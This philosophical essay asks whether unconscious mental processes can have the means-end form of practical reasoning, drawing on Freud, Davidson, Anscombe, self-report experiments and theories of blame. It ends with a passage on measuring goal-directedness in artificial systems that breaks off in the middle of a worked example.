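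In the chair episode, one part of Freud wants to be polite to the uncle, and another wants the young woman. The second part knows what reaching round her will do. Its desire causes him to insist on carrying the chair, but gives the polite part no reason to insist. On this view, the shared-form claim holds within each part, because a part is defined by its structure of belief, desire and action, but the claim fails between parts. De la Puente (2021), in *The Unconscious, Drive, and Desire in Anglo-Saxon Philosophy and Psychoanalysis*, attributes a view of this kind to Davidson, Richard Rorty and Marcia Cavell, on which unconscious attitudes have causal but not logical connections to conscious ones.

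Davidson points out that his argument doesn't require anything to be unconscious. The man on the tram can know that he is acting against his judgement. Unconscious states are an extra assumption, which may help explain behaviour when a person sincerely denies having the motive. So the argument shows at most that a mind could contain a second planner, not that the person would be unaware of it.

Some philosophers doubt that it shows even this. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* disputes John Heil's objection that a desire may simply be stronger than the person thinks it should be. The man ranks moving the branch low but wants it badly, which doesn't require a divided mind. Davidson would probably answer that this describes the irrationality without explaining how the desire overrode the man's principle.

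Davidson offered his theory as a defence of some of Freud's central ideas, but Smith (1999), in *Donald Davidson*, considers the two pictures of the mind deeply incompatible. The four features from 1915 give a good reason to agree. For Davidson, nobody can have a belief or desire in isolation. To believe that ice is melting, a person needs many other beliefs about ice and water, most of them true and consistent with one another. He allows for some disorder, but beyond a certain point it stops making sense to speak of beliefs. A region that tolerated any contradiction and ignored reality would be well past that point.

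The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum rejected the defence for other reasons. In *Does Freudian Theory Resolve “The Paradoxes of Irrationality”?*, he points out that Plato divided the soul long before Freud did, so the success of a divided-mind theory would be no particular credit to psychoanalysis (Grünbaum, 2012). He also denies that symptoms, dreams and slips generally fit the practical syllogism. Even if they did, he argues, we would still need independent evidence of the motive. We usually have such evidence in everyday life, where a man who works late for the money also talks about money and worries about his mortgage. Freud, however, mostly inferred the repressed motive from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. This objection seems right about the inkstand and most of the cases in the book, though it applies less to F., who had said what he wanted.

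### The censor

According to Freud, a thought must pass a test that he called censorship before it can become conscious. If it fails, it stays repressed. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre attacked this idea in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). The censor lets a man's hunger through but stops his desire for a friend's guest. To tell them apart, it must recognise the desire as the one to hide. Patients also change the subject or miss appointments just as the analyst gets close to the truth, which suggests that some part of them knows the truth. The censor must then be aware of the desire in order not to be aware of it, so Freud has explained a person's self-deception only by assuming a censor that deceives itself.

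One answer is that sorting doesn't require knowledge. An email filter separates junk from legitimate mail without understanding either. Similarly, a patient might avoid a topic because he grows anxious when the conversation approaches it, and the anxiety falls when his attention moves elsewhere. No part of him has to know what he is avoiding. This explanation works well for a patient who changes the subject, but it is less convincing if he prepares an elaborate quarrel in advance to keep the subject from coming up.

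Davidson's division of the mind is another way to explain how people can hide a desire from themselves. One part of the person knows about the desire and hides it from another part, which doesn't know. Sartre would say that this replaces one person with two, and his objection is reasonable if the hiding part is clever enough to outwit an analyst.

People may also be able to deceive themselves without knowing the truth. Grünbaum quotes Alfred Mele, who argued in 1997 that self-deception doesn't require believing something and also believing that it is false. A novelist who reads good reviews twice and skims the bad ones can end up with too high an opinion of her book without ever having believed that it was poor.

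Sartre's argument also assumes that whoever knows something is aware of knowing it, which Freud would not have granted. Without this assumption, a censor that recognises a desire is no more contradictory than a participant who picks the right shape while insisting that she saw nothing. The censor's cleverness is still a problem, though, because the experimental evidence for non-conscious processes that complex is weak.

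### Intention, mechanism or something else

The Australian philosopher Tamas Pataki thinks that people can intend to fulfil a wish in imagination, and take suitable steps, without awareness. In *Tamas Pataki's (2014) “Wish-fulfillment in philosophy and psychoanalysis”*, Sims (2014) explains that on this view people create evidence for something they would like to believe. For example, a man who exposes himself to women wants to believe that his genitals are impressive, and takes their shock as proof. To answer Sartre, Pataki suggests that people become absorbed in playing inner roles, often modelled on the parents who first looked after them. Each role has its own beliefs and desires, and one role can comfort the person without the others knowing how.

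Pataki's main example is a patient described by two psychoanalysts, the Sandlers, in 1978. *on the intentionality of wish-fulfilling thought and behaviour*, an essay on Pataki's theory, quotes the case at length. The patient was a successful scientist who always put off his work until the last minute. As the deadline approached, he panicked so vividly that he almost felt his mother was nagging and screaming at him. The Sandlers concluded that he delayed in order to have this experience because, though painful, it made him feel secure. Pataki emphasises how varied the delays were. The man strolled, ate and found other things to do, in "a thousand intentional acts pointing in the same direction".

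The essay proposes a simpler explanation. Success may have frightened the scientist because it meant breaking away from his mother, and every delay gave him some relief. The delays would then have a common cause but no common aim. Pataki asked why the man chose these particular ways of delaying. The essay's answer was that he may not have chosen them, since habit and past reward could have shaped them.

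Jim Hopkins, Sebastian Gardner and Mark Johnston all explain wish-fulfilment by processes below the level of intention. Hopkins starts from Freud's observation that when he ate anchovies in the evening, he grew thirsty in the night and dreamt of drinking. The thirst produced a dream of its satisfaction, which quieted it for a while. Freud did not believe that dreaming of water was a way to get it, so the dream involves no means-end belief. Gardner extends this kind of explanation to phantasy, the unconscious imagining that psychoanalysts find behind many symptoms, but treats self-deception separately, as a conflict between a buried belief and one that the person promotes in its place. Johnston speaks of mental tropisms, by analogy with the way plants bend toward light. Anxiety about whether something is true can lead directly to the belief that all is well because that belief reduces the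 anxiety, even though nobody carries out the process for that purpose.

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, agrees that hidden intentions are the wrong model, but he doesn't think the alternative is a blind mechanism. He thinks the unconscious is active in its own way, through the loose, shifting connections that Freud listed in 1915. One of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, used to leave the couch and move about the room as if Freud were going to hit him. In Lear's view, the patient was living out an old fear of his father rather than acting on a belief that Freud was dangerous, and his movement was meaningful even though he had no reason for it.

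These philosophers agree about most of what the patients did, so we can separate their accounts by asking what would happen if circumstances changed. Suppose the scientist's institute abolished deadlines, so that delay no longer led to panic. If Pataki is right, the scientist would stop delaying, because it no longer served its purpose, and look for another way to get himself scolded, perhaps by picking fights with the director. If he delays because success frightens him, he would go on delaying, and more comfortably than before. Johnston's account also implies that he would go on delaying, since a tropism responds to the anxiety and not the result. On Hopkins's or Gardner's account, his wish for his mother would probably be expressed in another image, and she might appear in his dreams. Lear, who sees repetition as a failure to find anything new, would expect the scientist to keep trying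 the old solution even though it no longer worked.

If the deadlines stay but his mother moves in and nags him every day, Pataki's scientist has what he wanted and could start work early. The frightened scientist has at least as much reason to delay as before.

Even this test could mislead. A repressed wish might survive a change because the person's unconscious beliefs don't yet reflect it, as with the rats that had to taste the sugar again. Pataki could then say that the scientist still has a plan, but an outdated one. To refute Pataki, someone would have to show that the scientist still delayed after his unconscious beliefs had changed to fit the new situation.

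Symbolic actions are harder for Pataki to explain. Freud described a girl who couldn't sleep unless her pillow was kept from touching the bedstead, which he interpreted as a wish to keep her parents apart. On Pataki's account, she believed that by separating the pillow from the bedstead she would separate her parents, though she didn't mistake her mother for a pillow. This has the form of a means-end belief, but it is hard to see what would sustain it when her parents shared a bed every night. Freud also reports that she insisted on leaving the door to their room ajar and, when she was younger, sometimes got to sleep between them, both of which were effective ways to keep them apart. If she had performed the pillow ritual only on nights when the door was shut, Pataki's explanation would be quite plausible. But she seems to have wanted both the ritual and the open door every night, which is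 more like acting out a wish than choosing a way to achieve it.

### Patients who test their therapists

The San Francisco psychoanalysts Joseph Weiss and Harold Sampson credited the unconscious with more planning than Pataki does, and unlike the philosophers they collected data. *The Psychoanalytic Process* (1986) presents their theory and their group's studies. They thought many patients suffer from frightening false beliefs formed in childhood, such as that a daughter who becomes independent will injure her mother. The patient unconsciously wants to disprove the belief and has a rough plan for doing so. She tests it on the therapist, for example by disagreeing with him and watching whether he is hurt. If he stays calm, he passes the test, and she can risk a little more. She keeps painful thoughts repressed while she unconsciously judges them dangerous, and lets them into awareness when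 she feels safe.

This is close to the boldest version of the shared-form claim, because the patient would have to hold a hypothesis, design a test, interpret the result and adjust her next step, all without awareness.

The group worked mainly from transcripts of the first 100 sessions of a patient they called Mrs. C. In one study, Suzanne Gassner and colleagues looked for thoughts that Mrs. C had kept out of mind in the early sessions and that emerged later without any interpretation by the analyst. If repressed wishes force their way out, as in Freud's early theory, she should have been tense when these thoughts emerged, or have felt little because they were disguised. If she let them in because it was safe, she should have been calm and involved. Raters found her no more anxious than at other times and more deeply engaged in what she was saying.

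George Silberschatz had judges pick out several dozen episodes in which Mrs. C. seemed to be testing a belief that she could easily harm other people. A second group rated how far the analyst had passed each test, and a third rated how Mrs. C. sounded before and after it. When the analyst passed a test, Mrs. C. tended to become more relaxed and bolder. Similarly, in later work on three short therapies, patients usually became more involved after interpretations that fitted the plan the researchers had worked out for them.

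Using separate groups of judges was a sensible precaution because it kept the people who rated Mrs. C.'s mood from simply inferring it from the analyst's score. But the central results come from one patient, and the judges who described her plan and chose the tests were familiar with the theory. Clinicians with the same training may agree and all be wrong. Grünbaum's demand for independent evidence of the motive applies here too.

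The results also have a simpler explanation. Most people relax when they say something risky and the other person reacts kindly. Mrs. C. could have felt relieved each time and slowly lost her fear of disagreeing, without ever having disagreed to test the analyst. This would explain equally well why she was calm when painful thoughts emerged, because fear can fade without anyone judging that it is now safe. The researchers also did not ask her during the sessions whether she was testing the analyst. Patients sometimes do this deliberately, so she might have said yes.

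Her choice of tests would be more informative than her relief. A patient testing whether disagreement hurts people should lose interest in the question once she has a clear answer, and move on to the next belief. If she learned that the analyst had promised his supervisor to stay calm whatever she said, his calmness would no longer be evidence, and she would need a different test. A patient who was only losing her fear would have no reason to change her approach.

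## Whether acting for a goal requires knowing what one is doing

Suppose Mrs. C. did disagree with her analyst in order to test him. If asked why she was testing him, she would presumably have said she wasn't aware of doing so. For Anscombe, if that answer was true, she was not testing him intentionally. Several philosophers have built on this thought, which leads to the strongest objection to the shared-form claim. The objection is that a person who acts for an end must know that she is doing so.

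### Asking why

In *Intention*, Anscombe tests whether an action is intentional by asking "Why?" She holds that a person rejects the question if they answer that they did not know they were doing that. Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, gives the example of Jones, who flips a light switch and wakes the dog. When a friend asks why he woke the dog, Jones says he had no idea it was there. He turned on the light intentionally but did not wake the dog intentionally, although he did both with one movement.

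Someone who instead answers "for no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it" accepts the question and admits that she knew she was doing it. Anscombe therefore requires knowledge of the action but allows some ignorance of the motive.

She also means a particular kind of knowledge, practical knowledge, which covers what one is doing and what one is doing it for. A man who sees a face at the window, jumps and knocks a cup off the table knows at once, without evidence, what made him do it. This is not practical knowledge, because the face only startled him and was not his reason for doing anything.

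Anscombe explains practical knowledge by comparing two lists. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's list is wrong. But if the shopping list says "butter", the man has bought the wrong thing. Practical knowledge guides action as the shopping list does, and when the two don't match, the mistake is in the action. Someone can even have this knowledge of a project she directs without ever seeing it.

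David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that intention involves self-knowledge, or at least belief about oneself. For Velleman, intending to cross the room is roughly expecting to cross it, with an expectation that helps bring the crossing about because people want to understand what they are doing. Setiya treats an intention as a belief about what one is doing that also motivates one to do it. He adds that acting for a reason involves a belief about what that reason is.

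Matthew Boyle and Sebastian Rödl go further and treat self-consciousness as the form of rational action, rather than an extra part that a goal-seeking process could have or lack. On their view, when a rational person does something for a reason, her doing it and her understanding of herself as doing it for that reason are the same thing. Promising offers a rough comparison, since someone who says the words "I promise" in a language she doesn't know hasn't made even a simpler sort of promise.

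### The argument and its target

Put together, these ideas give an argument against the shared-form claim:

1. Non-conscious activity shares the form of practical reason only if it includes things that people do intentionally, for the sake of an end.
2. A person does something intentionally only if the question "Why?", asked in the sense that calls for a reason, applies to her doing it.
3. The question does not apply if she is unaware that she is doing it.
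4. In the non-conscious cases, the person is unaware of doing the thing that is supposed to serve the end.
5. So she does not do it intentionally, and the case does not share the form of practical reason.

The argument counts most directly against the most modest version of the claim, that a means-end explanation fits conscious and non-conscious cases alike. If "to let in some air" explains the lecturer's action just as it would explain a deliberate one, then it gives his reason, and he has to know what he is doing. The stronger versions concern processes and abilities. Anscombe could accept that a representation of fresh air and a representation of the window combined to move his arm, but she would deny that this was practical reasoning on his part.

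The fourth premise is false of many of the experiments. The students squeezing a handgrip knew they were squeezing it, and were unaware only of some hidden verbs. Even the lecturer is a doubtful example of someone acting intentionally without awareness. If he can tell a colleague at once that he is letting some air in, he seems to have had practical knowledge, but then he was also aware of opening the window. If he has to look at his hand to find out, he was unaware, and the third premise implies that he wasn't opening the window intentionally.

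Anscombe's own book gives a defender of the shared-form claim some support, because she allows that animals have intentions. A cat stalks a bird although it can't say what it is doing, and perhaps the distracted lecturer pursues fresh air in the same way. Boyle and Rödl could accept this and reply that the cat's pursuit has a different form from a rational person's, so the comparison supports them. The dispute is then about the first premise. Anyone who thinks a cat can reason from ends to means will say that intentional action, as Anscombe defines it for people, is only one kind of practical reasoning.

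### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's famous counterexample comes from "Intending", a 1974 lecture reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man wants to make ten copies of what he is writing, using carbon paper, which transfers the marks from each page to the one below. He presses as hard as he can but doubts that the tenth copy will be legible. If all ten come out, he has made ten legible copies intentionally, even though he didn't know or even believe that he was doing so while he wrote.

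Kneer reports in *Success and Knowledge in action* that nearly everyone has rejected Anscombe's thesis because of this example. He also makes an objection he considers more powerful, that the man can't know he will succeed while he is still writing, because it isn't yet a fact that he will.

The second objection has a fairly good answer. People are often in the middle of doing things they never finish. If a bus hits a woman halfway across the road, she was still crossing it, and she could know that without having reached the other side. Likewise, the man might know that he is making ten copies without knowing that there will be ten. This answer works less well against Davidson's original example, where the man can't tell whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it isn't, he isn't making ten copies even now.

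Some defenders of Anscombe add details to Davidson's example. If the man planned to check the bottom sheet and start over if it was too faint, he would know that he was making ten copies, and the first attempt would be one stage of the job. If he had only one attempt and never saw the result, his success would be partly luck, and it would be less obvious that he made the tenth copy intentionally. But people usually say that a basketball player who sinks a difficult shot meant to do it, however unsure she was, so Davidson's verdict remains plausible.

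The thesis that acting for a goal requires knowing what one is doing still has supporters. *What is the moral of davidson's carbon copier?* argues that it is worth keeping. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* argues that philosophers often reject it because they misread it by assuming a causal theory of action, in which mental states cause the movement. Anscombe did not hold that theory. She was describing how the parts of an action are organised towards an end, and it is easier to see how an agent could know that organisation without first observing the result.

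Whoever is right, the example gives little support to the shared-form claim. The man knows that he is writing, that he is pressing hard, and why. He is unsure only about a result. In an earlier essay, "Agency", Davidson accepted that people must know what they are doing under at least one description. Hunter (2015) argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, against the standard interpretation, that Davidson and Anscombe basically agreed about practical knowledge. So the third premise could be weakened to require only that the person know the action in question under some description. A lecturer who has to look at his hand to find out what it is doing fails this weaker test as well. He knows that he is lecturing, but that is a different action.

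### Motives that people discover later

Lumer discusses Freud's case of a neurologist who found an old wooden stethoscope while rearranging his consulting room. After thinking about where to put it, he placed it on his desk, exactly between his own chair and the patient's. A long analysis suggested that the stethoscope stood for both closeness to his patients and a barrier against them.

The neurologist knew that he was putting a stethoscope on his desk but not that he was putting up a barrier, so on Anscombe's view he didn't put up the barrier intentionally. A psychoanalyst would object that he chose the spot to have a barrier and couldn't say so because of repression. Frey answers that if a person learns from evidence that he was doing something, he wasn't doing it intentionally. But this only repeats the third premise, which the psychoanalyst rejects.

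The patient might discover his motive in two ways. He might say "Yes, of course, that's why I put it there", as people do when a friend reminds them of a reason they had forgotten. Or he might work it out from his associations, as he would work out a stranger's motive. The desire could have influenced him in both cases, but only in the first does he speak with the authority people usually have about their own reasons. But a patient may also feel that he recognises a motive because his analyst has been suggesting it for months.

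Lumer points out that the interpretation relies entirely on the neurologist's own ideas, and that Freud's description doesn't show how much the hidden desires contributed. Several places on the desk would have done about equally well, so a slight inclination could have decided between them. The example would be more convincing if the patient's chair had moved and the neurologist had moved the stethoscope to match, without noticing why.

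### What people say about their choices

Experiments suggest that people are often wrong about why they chose something. The most influential are in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In a supposed consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. A similar effect appeared when 378 people compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells.

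In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean" with "moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the words had probably affected them. These reports were not very accurate. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while far more students reported one on others than the pairs could have affected.

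Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which doesn't help solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight instead of the swinging cord.

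People also report influences that don't exist. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their judgements and instead name whatever seems plausible.

They admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the interviewers questioned them after the choice rather than during it. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that the review of earlier research is selective. They also think the results could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

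Even if the findings are correct, they don't refute Anscombe. The passers-by knew they were choosing a pair of stockings, and knew they were doing it because someone had asked them to pick the best. They were unaware only of an influence on their choice. The findings would be a bigger problem for Setiya, because he holds that acting for a reason involves a belief about that reason. If such beliefs were usually wrong, his account would fit few actions.

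### Reasons and other influences

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) thinks the passers-by who chose a pair of stockings may well have been right about their reasons. He distinguishes the considerations people act on, which they take to be true and to favour the action, from everything else that influences them. "This pair is smoother" is such a consideration. Nobody thought "this pair is on the right, so it must be the best". The position may explain why the pair seemed smoother, in which case people reported their reason correctly even though they were mistaken about the stockings.

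Sandis's other example is Professor Moody, who thinks he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect his judgement. On a bad day he finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though he might have found it imaginative on a good day. His reason for the low mark is that the reference is pedestrian, and his mood explains why he thinks so. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself.

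The distinction is sound, but it doesn't prove that the passers-by reported their reasons correctly. Some of them may have picked the right-hand pair for no reason and noticed how smooth it was only when the interviewer asked for an explanation. The interviewers asked only after the choice, so the answers fit both possibilities. The students' explanations for "Tide" look more like inventions, because a person who has to name a detergent doesn't need a reason for naming the first one she thinks of.

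Sandis's distinction also limits what such experiments can contribute to the shared-form claim. The position of the stockings influenced people's choices without being a premise in any reasoning, conscious or unconscious. Choosing from the right did nothing to help them find the best pair. Even if such hidden influences were everywhere, that would not show that there is hidden means-end reasoning.

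The philosopher Peter Carruthers draws a much more radical conclusion from such research: people never consciously decide to do anything, and they learn of their own decisions by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. If he is right, everyone is in the detective's position, even about their most deliberate actions, and Anscombe's account fails completely. Carruthers cites a 1992 experiment in which people chose which index finger to move while a magnetic pulse stimulated one side of the brain. When the pulse was over the motor area and they moved within 200 milliseconds, they used the finger opposite the stimulated side 80% of the time, and they noticed no influence.

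Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, replies that the pulse had no such effect on people who took longer, and that it is unclear how the participants described their choices. A person could also be pushed towards one finger without noticing and still be aware of choosing it. Shepherd imagines a father who gives the last ice cream to his daughter because he pictures how happy she will be. He doesn't realise that he favours her, and he later says she deserved it most, but he is still aware of having decided to give it to her.

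### Lumer's compromise

Lumer requires awareness for action in one sense of the word but not in another. In the broad sense, an action is behaviour that an intention causes in the normal way, and the intention need not be conscious. If the lecturer non-consciously decides to open the window and this makes him open it, he has performed an action in this sense, and Lumer calls it "unconsciously intentional".

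The lecturer's opening of the window isn't an action in what Lumer calls the emphatic sense, because it is not fully his own. That would require an intention that combines his conscious attitudes towards opening the window, but his wish for a clean recording could not count against the idea. Lumer says the same of cases where the person would have made the same choice consciously, because the action still escaped conscious control. In *Automatic Actions* (2017), he classifies most kinds of automatic behaviour as intentional actions too.

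Lumer's two senses are less distinct than they sound, since he accepts that people can often interrupt such actions. If the thought of the microphone would have stopped the lecturer's hand halfway to the catch, his other concerns could still have some influence on what he did.

The compromise also depends on the scientific claim that a person must be conscious of information before they can weigh it against their other concerns. If experiments showed that people can weigh several concerns without awareness, Lumer would have less reason to deny that actions done without awareness are fully the person's own. Anscombe's view would be unaffected, since her reason for requiring knowledge has nothing to do with what it helps the brain do. Lumer's approach seems more useful in the lecturer's case, because it lets experiments settle whether a goal guided his hand and treats his control over the action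 as a further question.

### Awareness without feeling

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) seems to contradict Lumer by arguing that even a moral agent doesn't need consciousness. Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a sophisticated robot without consciousness, and asks whether it could still act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did.

Semler and Lumer mean different things by "consciousness". Semler means felt experience, and accepts that moral agency requires access consciousness. Lumer is concerned with access, which he attributes to the global workspace. A being that could use everything it knew in making a decision would therefore satisfy Lumer's main reason for requiring consciousness, even if it felt nothing. Feeling without such access would not satisfy it, as in the case of a lecturer who felt the stale air but couldn't use what he knew about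 the microphone.

Semler first argues that action doesn't require feeling. On the standard theory, intentional action requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Intending to raise an arm is more like having a plan than a sensation, though the arm may feel heavy.

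Semler divides responding to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose the quickest way home would injure a bystander. A moral agent has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against going that way, and be able to change course because of it. All three are ways of using information. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler replies that people usually do, but that they can also decide by reasoning without feeling that pull, and that feelings such as fear sometimes lead them to decide wrongly.

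The examples are persuasive about particular beliefs and desires, but they all involve people who have feelings. Perhaps nobody would want a marker, or anything else, if nothing had ever felt good or bad to them. Semler answers that popular theories define a desire by its role in producing action, so the argument is only as strong as those theories. The argument also does not challenge Anscombe's requirement, because knowing what one is doing need not feel like anything.

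### Blame for actions outside awareness

Lumer concludes that people are never directly responsible for actions that result from non-conscious deliberation. He thinks the purpose of blame and punishment is to discourage harmful actions. A person who doesn't consciously expect a harmful result can't connect it with its wrongness or with the penalty, so the threat of punishment has no effect on her.

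An agent may still be indirectly responsible if she should have taken precautions. Lumer describes the president of a search committee who rejects the better of two candidates because he reminds her, without her realizing it, of her ex-husband. She exaggerates his faults and sincerely believes that the other candidate is better. She is still to blame, because the decision was important and she could have guarded against bias by assessing the candidates point by point. The neurologist had no such duty when he found a place for his stethoscope.

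Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, proposes that people are blameworthy only for responses to a reason they are conscious of, which need not be the reason that moves them. His example is Zac, who takes a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. Zac's motive is an unconscious desire to impress his dead father, but he is still to blame because he took the bag in spite of what he consciously believed about its owner. If taking the bag also signaled a sniper to shoot the mayor, and Zac had no idea, he wouldn't be to blame for the signal.

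Forgetting is a difficult case for any such requirement. The philosopher George Sher describes a mother who spends hours sorting out trouble at her children's school and forgets the family dog in a hot car. Sher considers her blameworthy although she wasn't thinking about the dog. Hatcher believes his version of the requirement can explain this judgment better than earlier versions.

Suppose the lecturer had walked past a notice warning of the window's loose frame without taking it in, and the frame fell on a student when he opened the window. If he was unaware of opening it, Lumer would not hold him directly responsible. Lumer might still blame him if the lecturer knew he tended to open things while lecturing and had done nothing about it. Neither judgment would determine whether he opened the window to get fresh air.

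## Testing whether an artificial system pursues goals

In some lecture halls, a motor opens the windows when a sensor detects that carbon dioxide has passed a set limit. The controller presumably feels nothing, but that doesn't settle whether it has a goal. A rat can pass psychologists' tests for goal-directed action without anyone knowing whether it is conscious. If animals and people can pursue goals without awareness, a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't show that it has no goals.

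The simple controller fails for a different reason. It has no means-end belief, so if builders put a busy garage outside, it would keep opening the window and letting in the fumes.

The human evidence also gives little reason to think that an unconscious machine would be limited to one step of reasoning. People seem to need awareness to chain several steps or weigh several options, but that may be because information in the human brain becomes widely available only by becoming conscious. An artificial system could be built, like Semler's imaginary robot, to use everything it knows in a decision without feeling anything.

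### Ends of one's own

Some philosophers think that genuine goals require more than means-end structure. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They regard an AI system's goals as more apparent than real because the system optimises an objective that somebody else specified. They count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent because it continually adjusts what it does to stay alive, so their objection is not that AI systems are unconscious.

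Formosa and colleagues think a fully autonomous agent must also set and revise its own goals, have worthwhile options, and be able to reflect critically on its values. They compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed values that others imposed on them, except that the systems can't question their own values.

Whether a system pursues a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. A courier whose employer sends her to Leeds still has the goal of reaching Leeds, and looks up the trains to get there. A bacterium doesn't choose survival as its goal either. Pursuing a goal also doesn't require self-maintenance, because a hunger striker pursues a goal at the expense of her own body. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go.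 But the car has to work out for itself how to get there, and they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires the final goal to come from outside.

The requirement of self-reflection is harder to dismiss. Boyle and Rödl would presumably support it, while anyone who thinks a cat can reason from ends to means will reject it. Reflection matters for deciding whether to blame a system or respect its choices, which are the questions that mainly concern Formosa and colleagues.

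### Outcomes, goals and coherence

A better ventilation system might predict how opening the window, opening the door or running a fan would affect the air, and choose the best option. On most days, someone watching the room could not distinguish it from the simple controller.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes outcome-directed systems from goal-directed ones. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour tends to produce a certain result, and goal-directed if it does so using real internal representations of goals and how to achieve them. Both ventilation systems are outcome-directed, since they tend to produce fresh air, but only the better one is goal-directed. An observer can tell from behaviour alone that a system is outcome-directed, but to establish that it is goal-directed, she has to examine its internal workings or at least devise conditions in which different mechanisms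 would produce different behaviour.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that philosophers who look for goals inside a system have overlooked unity of purpose, which the behavioural approach builds in. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it does, a method he called the intentional stance. This method works only if the system behaves fairly consistently, because no set of goals would predict the movements of something that constantly undid its own work. Internal representations don't guarantee this consistency. A system might contain real representations of two goals and alternate between them in a way that advances neither.

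Shea requires mechanisms that keep a system's aims coherent. If the hall had one program for fresh air and another for warmth, each might correctly work out how to reach its own goal, yet together they might spend all night opening windows and turning up the radiators. Shea's own example, in the summary *Representation and Agency*, is a man at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants his friends to think well of him. Unless he weighs the two goals in a fairly stable way, he will gorge himself at one moment and try to repair his reputation the next.

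This resembles Bayne's requirement that a person's goal should respond to her other aims, but Shea makes it a matter of degree and doesn't connect it with consciousness. He also points out that a system needs such mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing goals, because it has more ways to defeat itself. People are often incoherent, so the standard can't be very strict.

### Five kinds of more and less

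Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that a single scale can measure agency. He proposes five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance.
- Autonomy: it starts acting without a prompt, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
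- Efficacy: it affects the world without a person carrying out its suggestions.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, and has learned that some results are worth having only because they lead to others.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

All living things have the lowest level of goal-directedness, and so does a chess program that we can predict by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung reserves the higher level for systems that calculate an action's value, such as V(a), afresh from its possible results instead of relying on a stored value, such as Q(a).

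To act for reasons, a system also needs beliefs that it can combine with other beliefs and with various desires, and adjust in light of new evidence. Dung proposes that it is enough to have such beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether both are necessary, and he doesn't assume that either requires consciousness.

On this account, the disagreement with Formosa and colleagues is less stark than it looks. A system that can't reflect on its ends scores low on intentionality, but it may still plan well. The scores also change as people put the same technology to new uses. Dung observes that language models, which are programs trained to continue text, only produce words, so they can't affect the world unless someone augments them. Engineers now build coding agents on such models and let the agents work out the intermediate steps.

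### Scoring behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea that goals are whatever helps to predict behaviour into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG scores how much better than chance an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given goal.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, at random. It moves one way and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The observer supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, and assigns a utility U of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. A mouse that wants cheese might still be clumsy, so she considers every level of competence. For each level, she takes the pattern of choices that is as random as possible while still achieving that much utility on average. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) She then picks the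 pattern that best predicts the real mouse and subtracts the accuracy of blind guessing:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual way of choosing, and π′ is one of the patterns she is comparing with it. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and n_D is the number of options. E stands for the average over what the system really does. For a single decision d in a situation s, the patterns have the form

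π′(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers all the options d′ and β measures competence. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they favour the goal more and more strongly.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then also 80%, which corresponds to β = ln 2, and the score is

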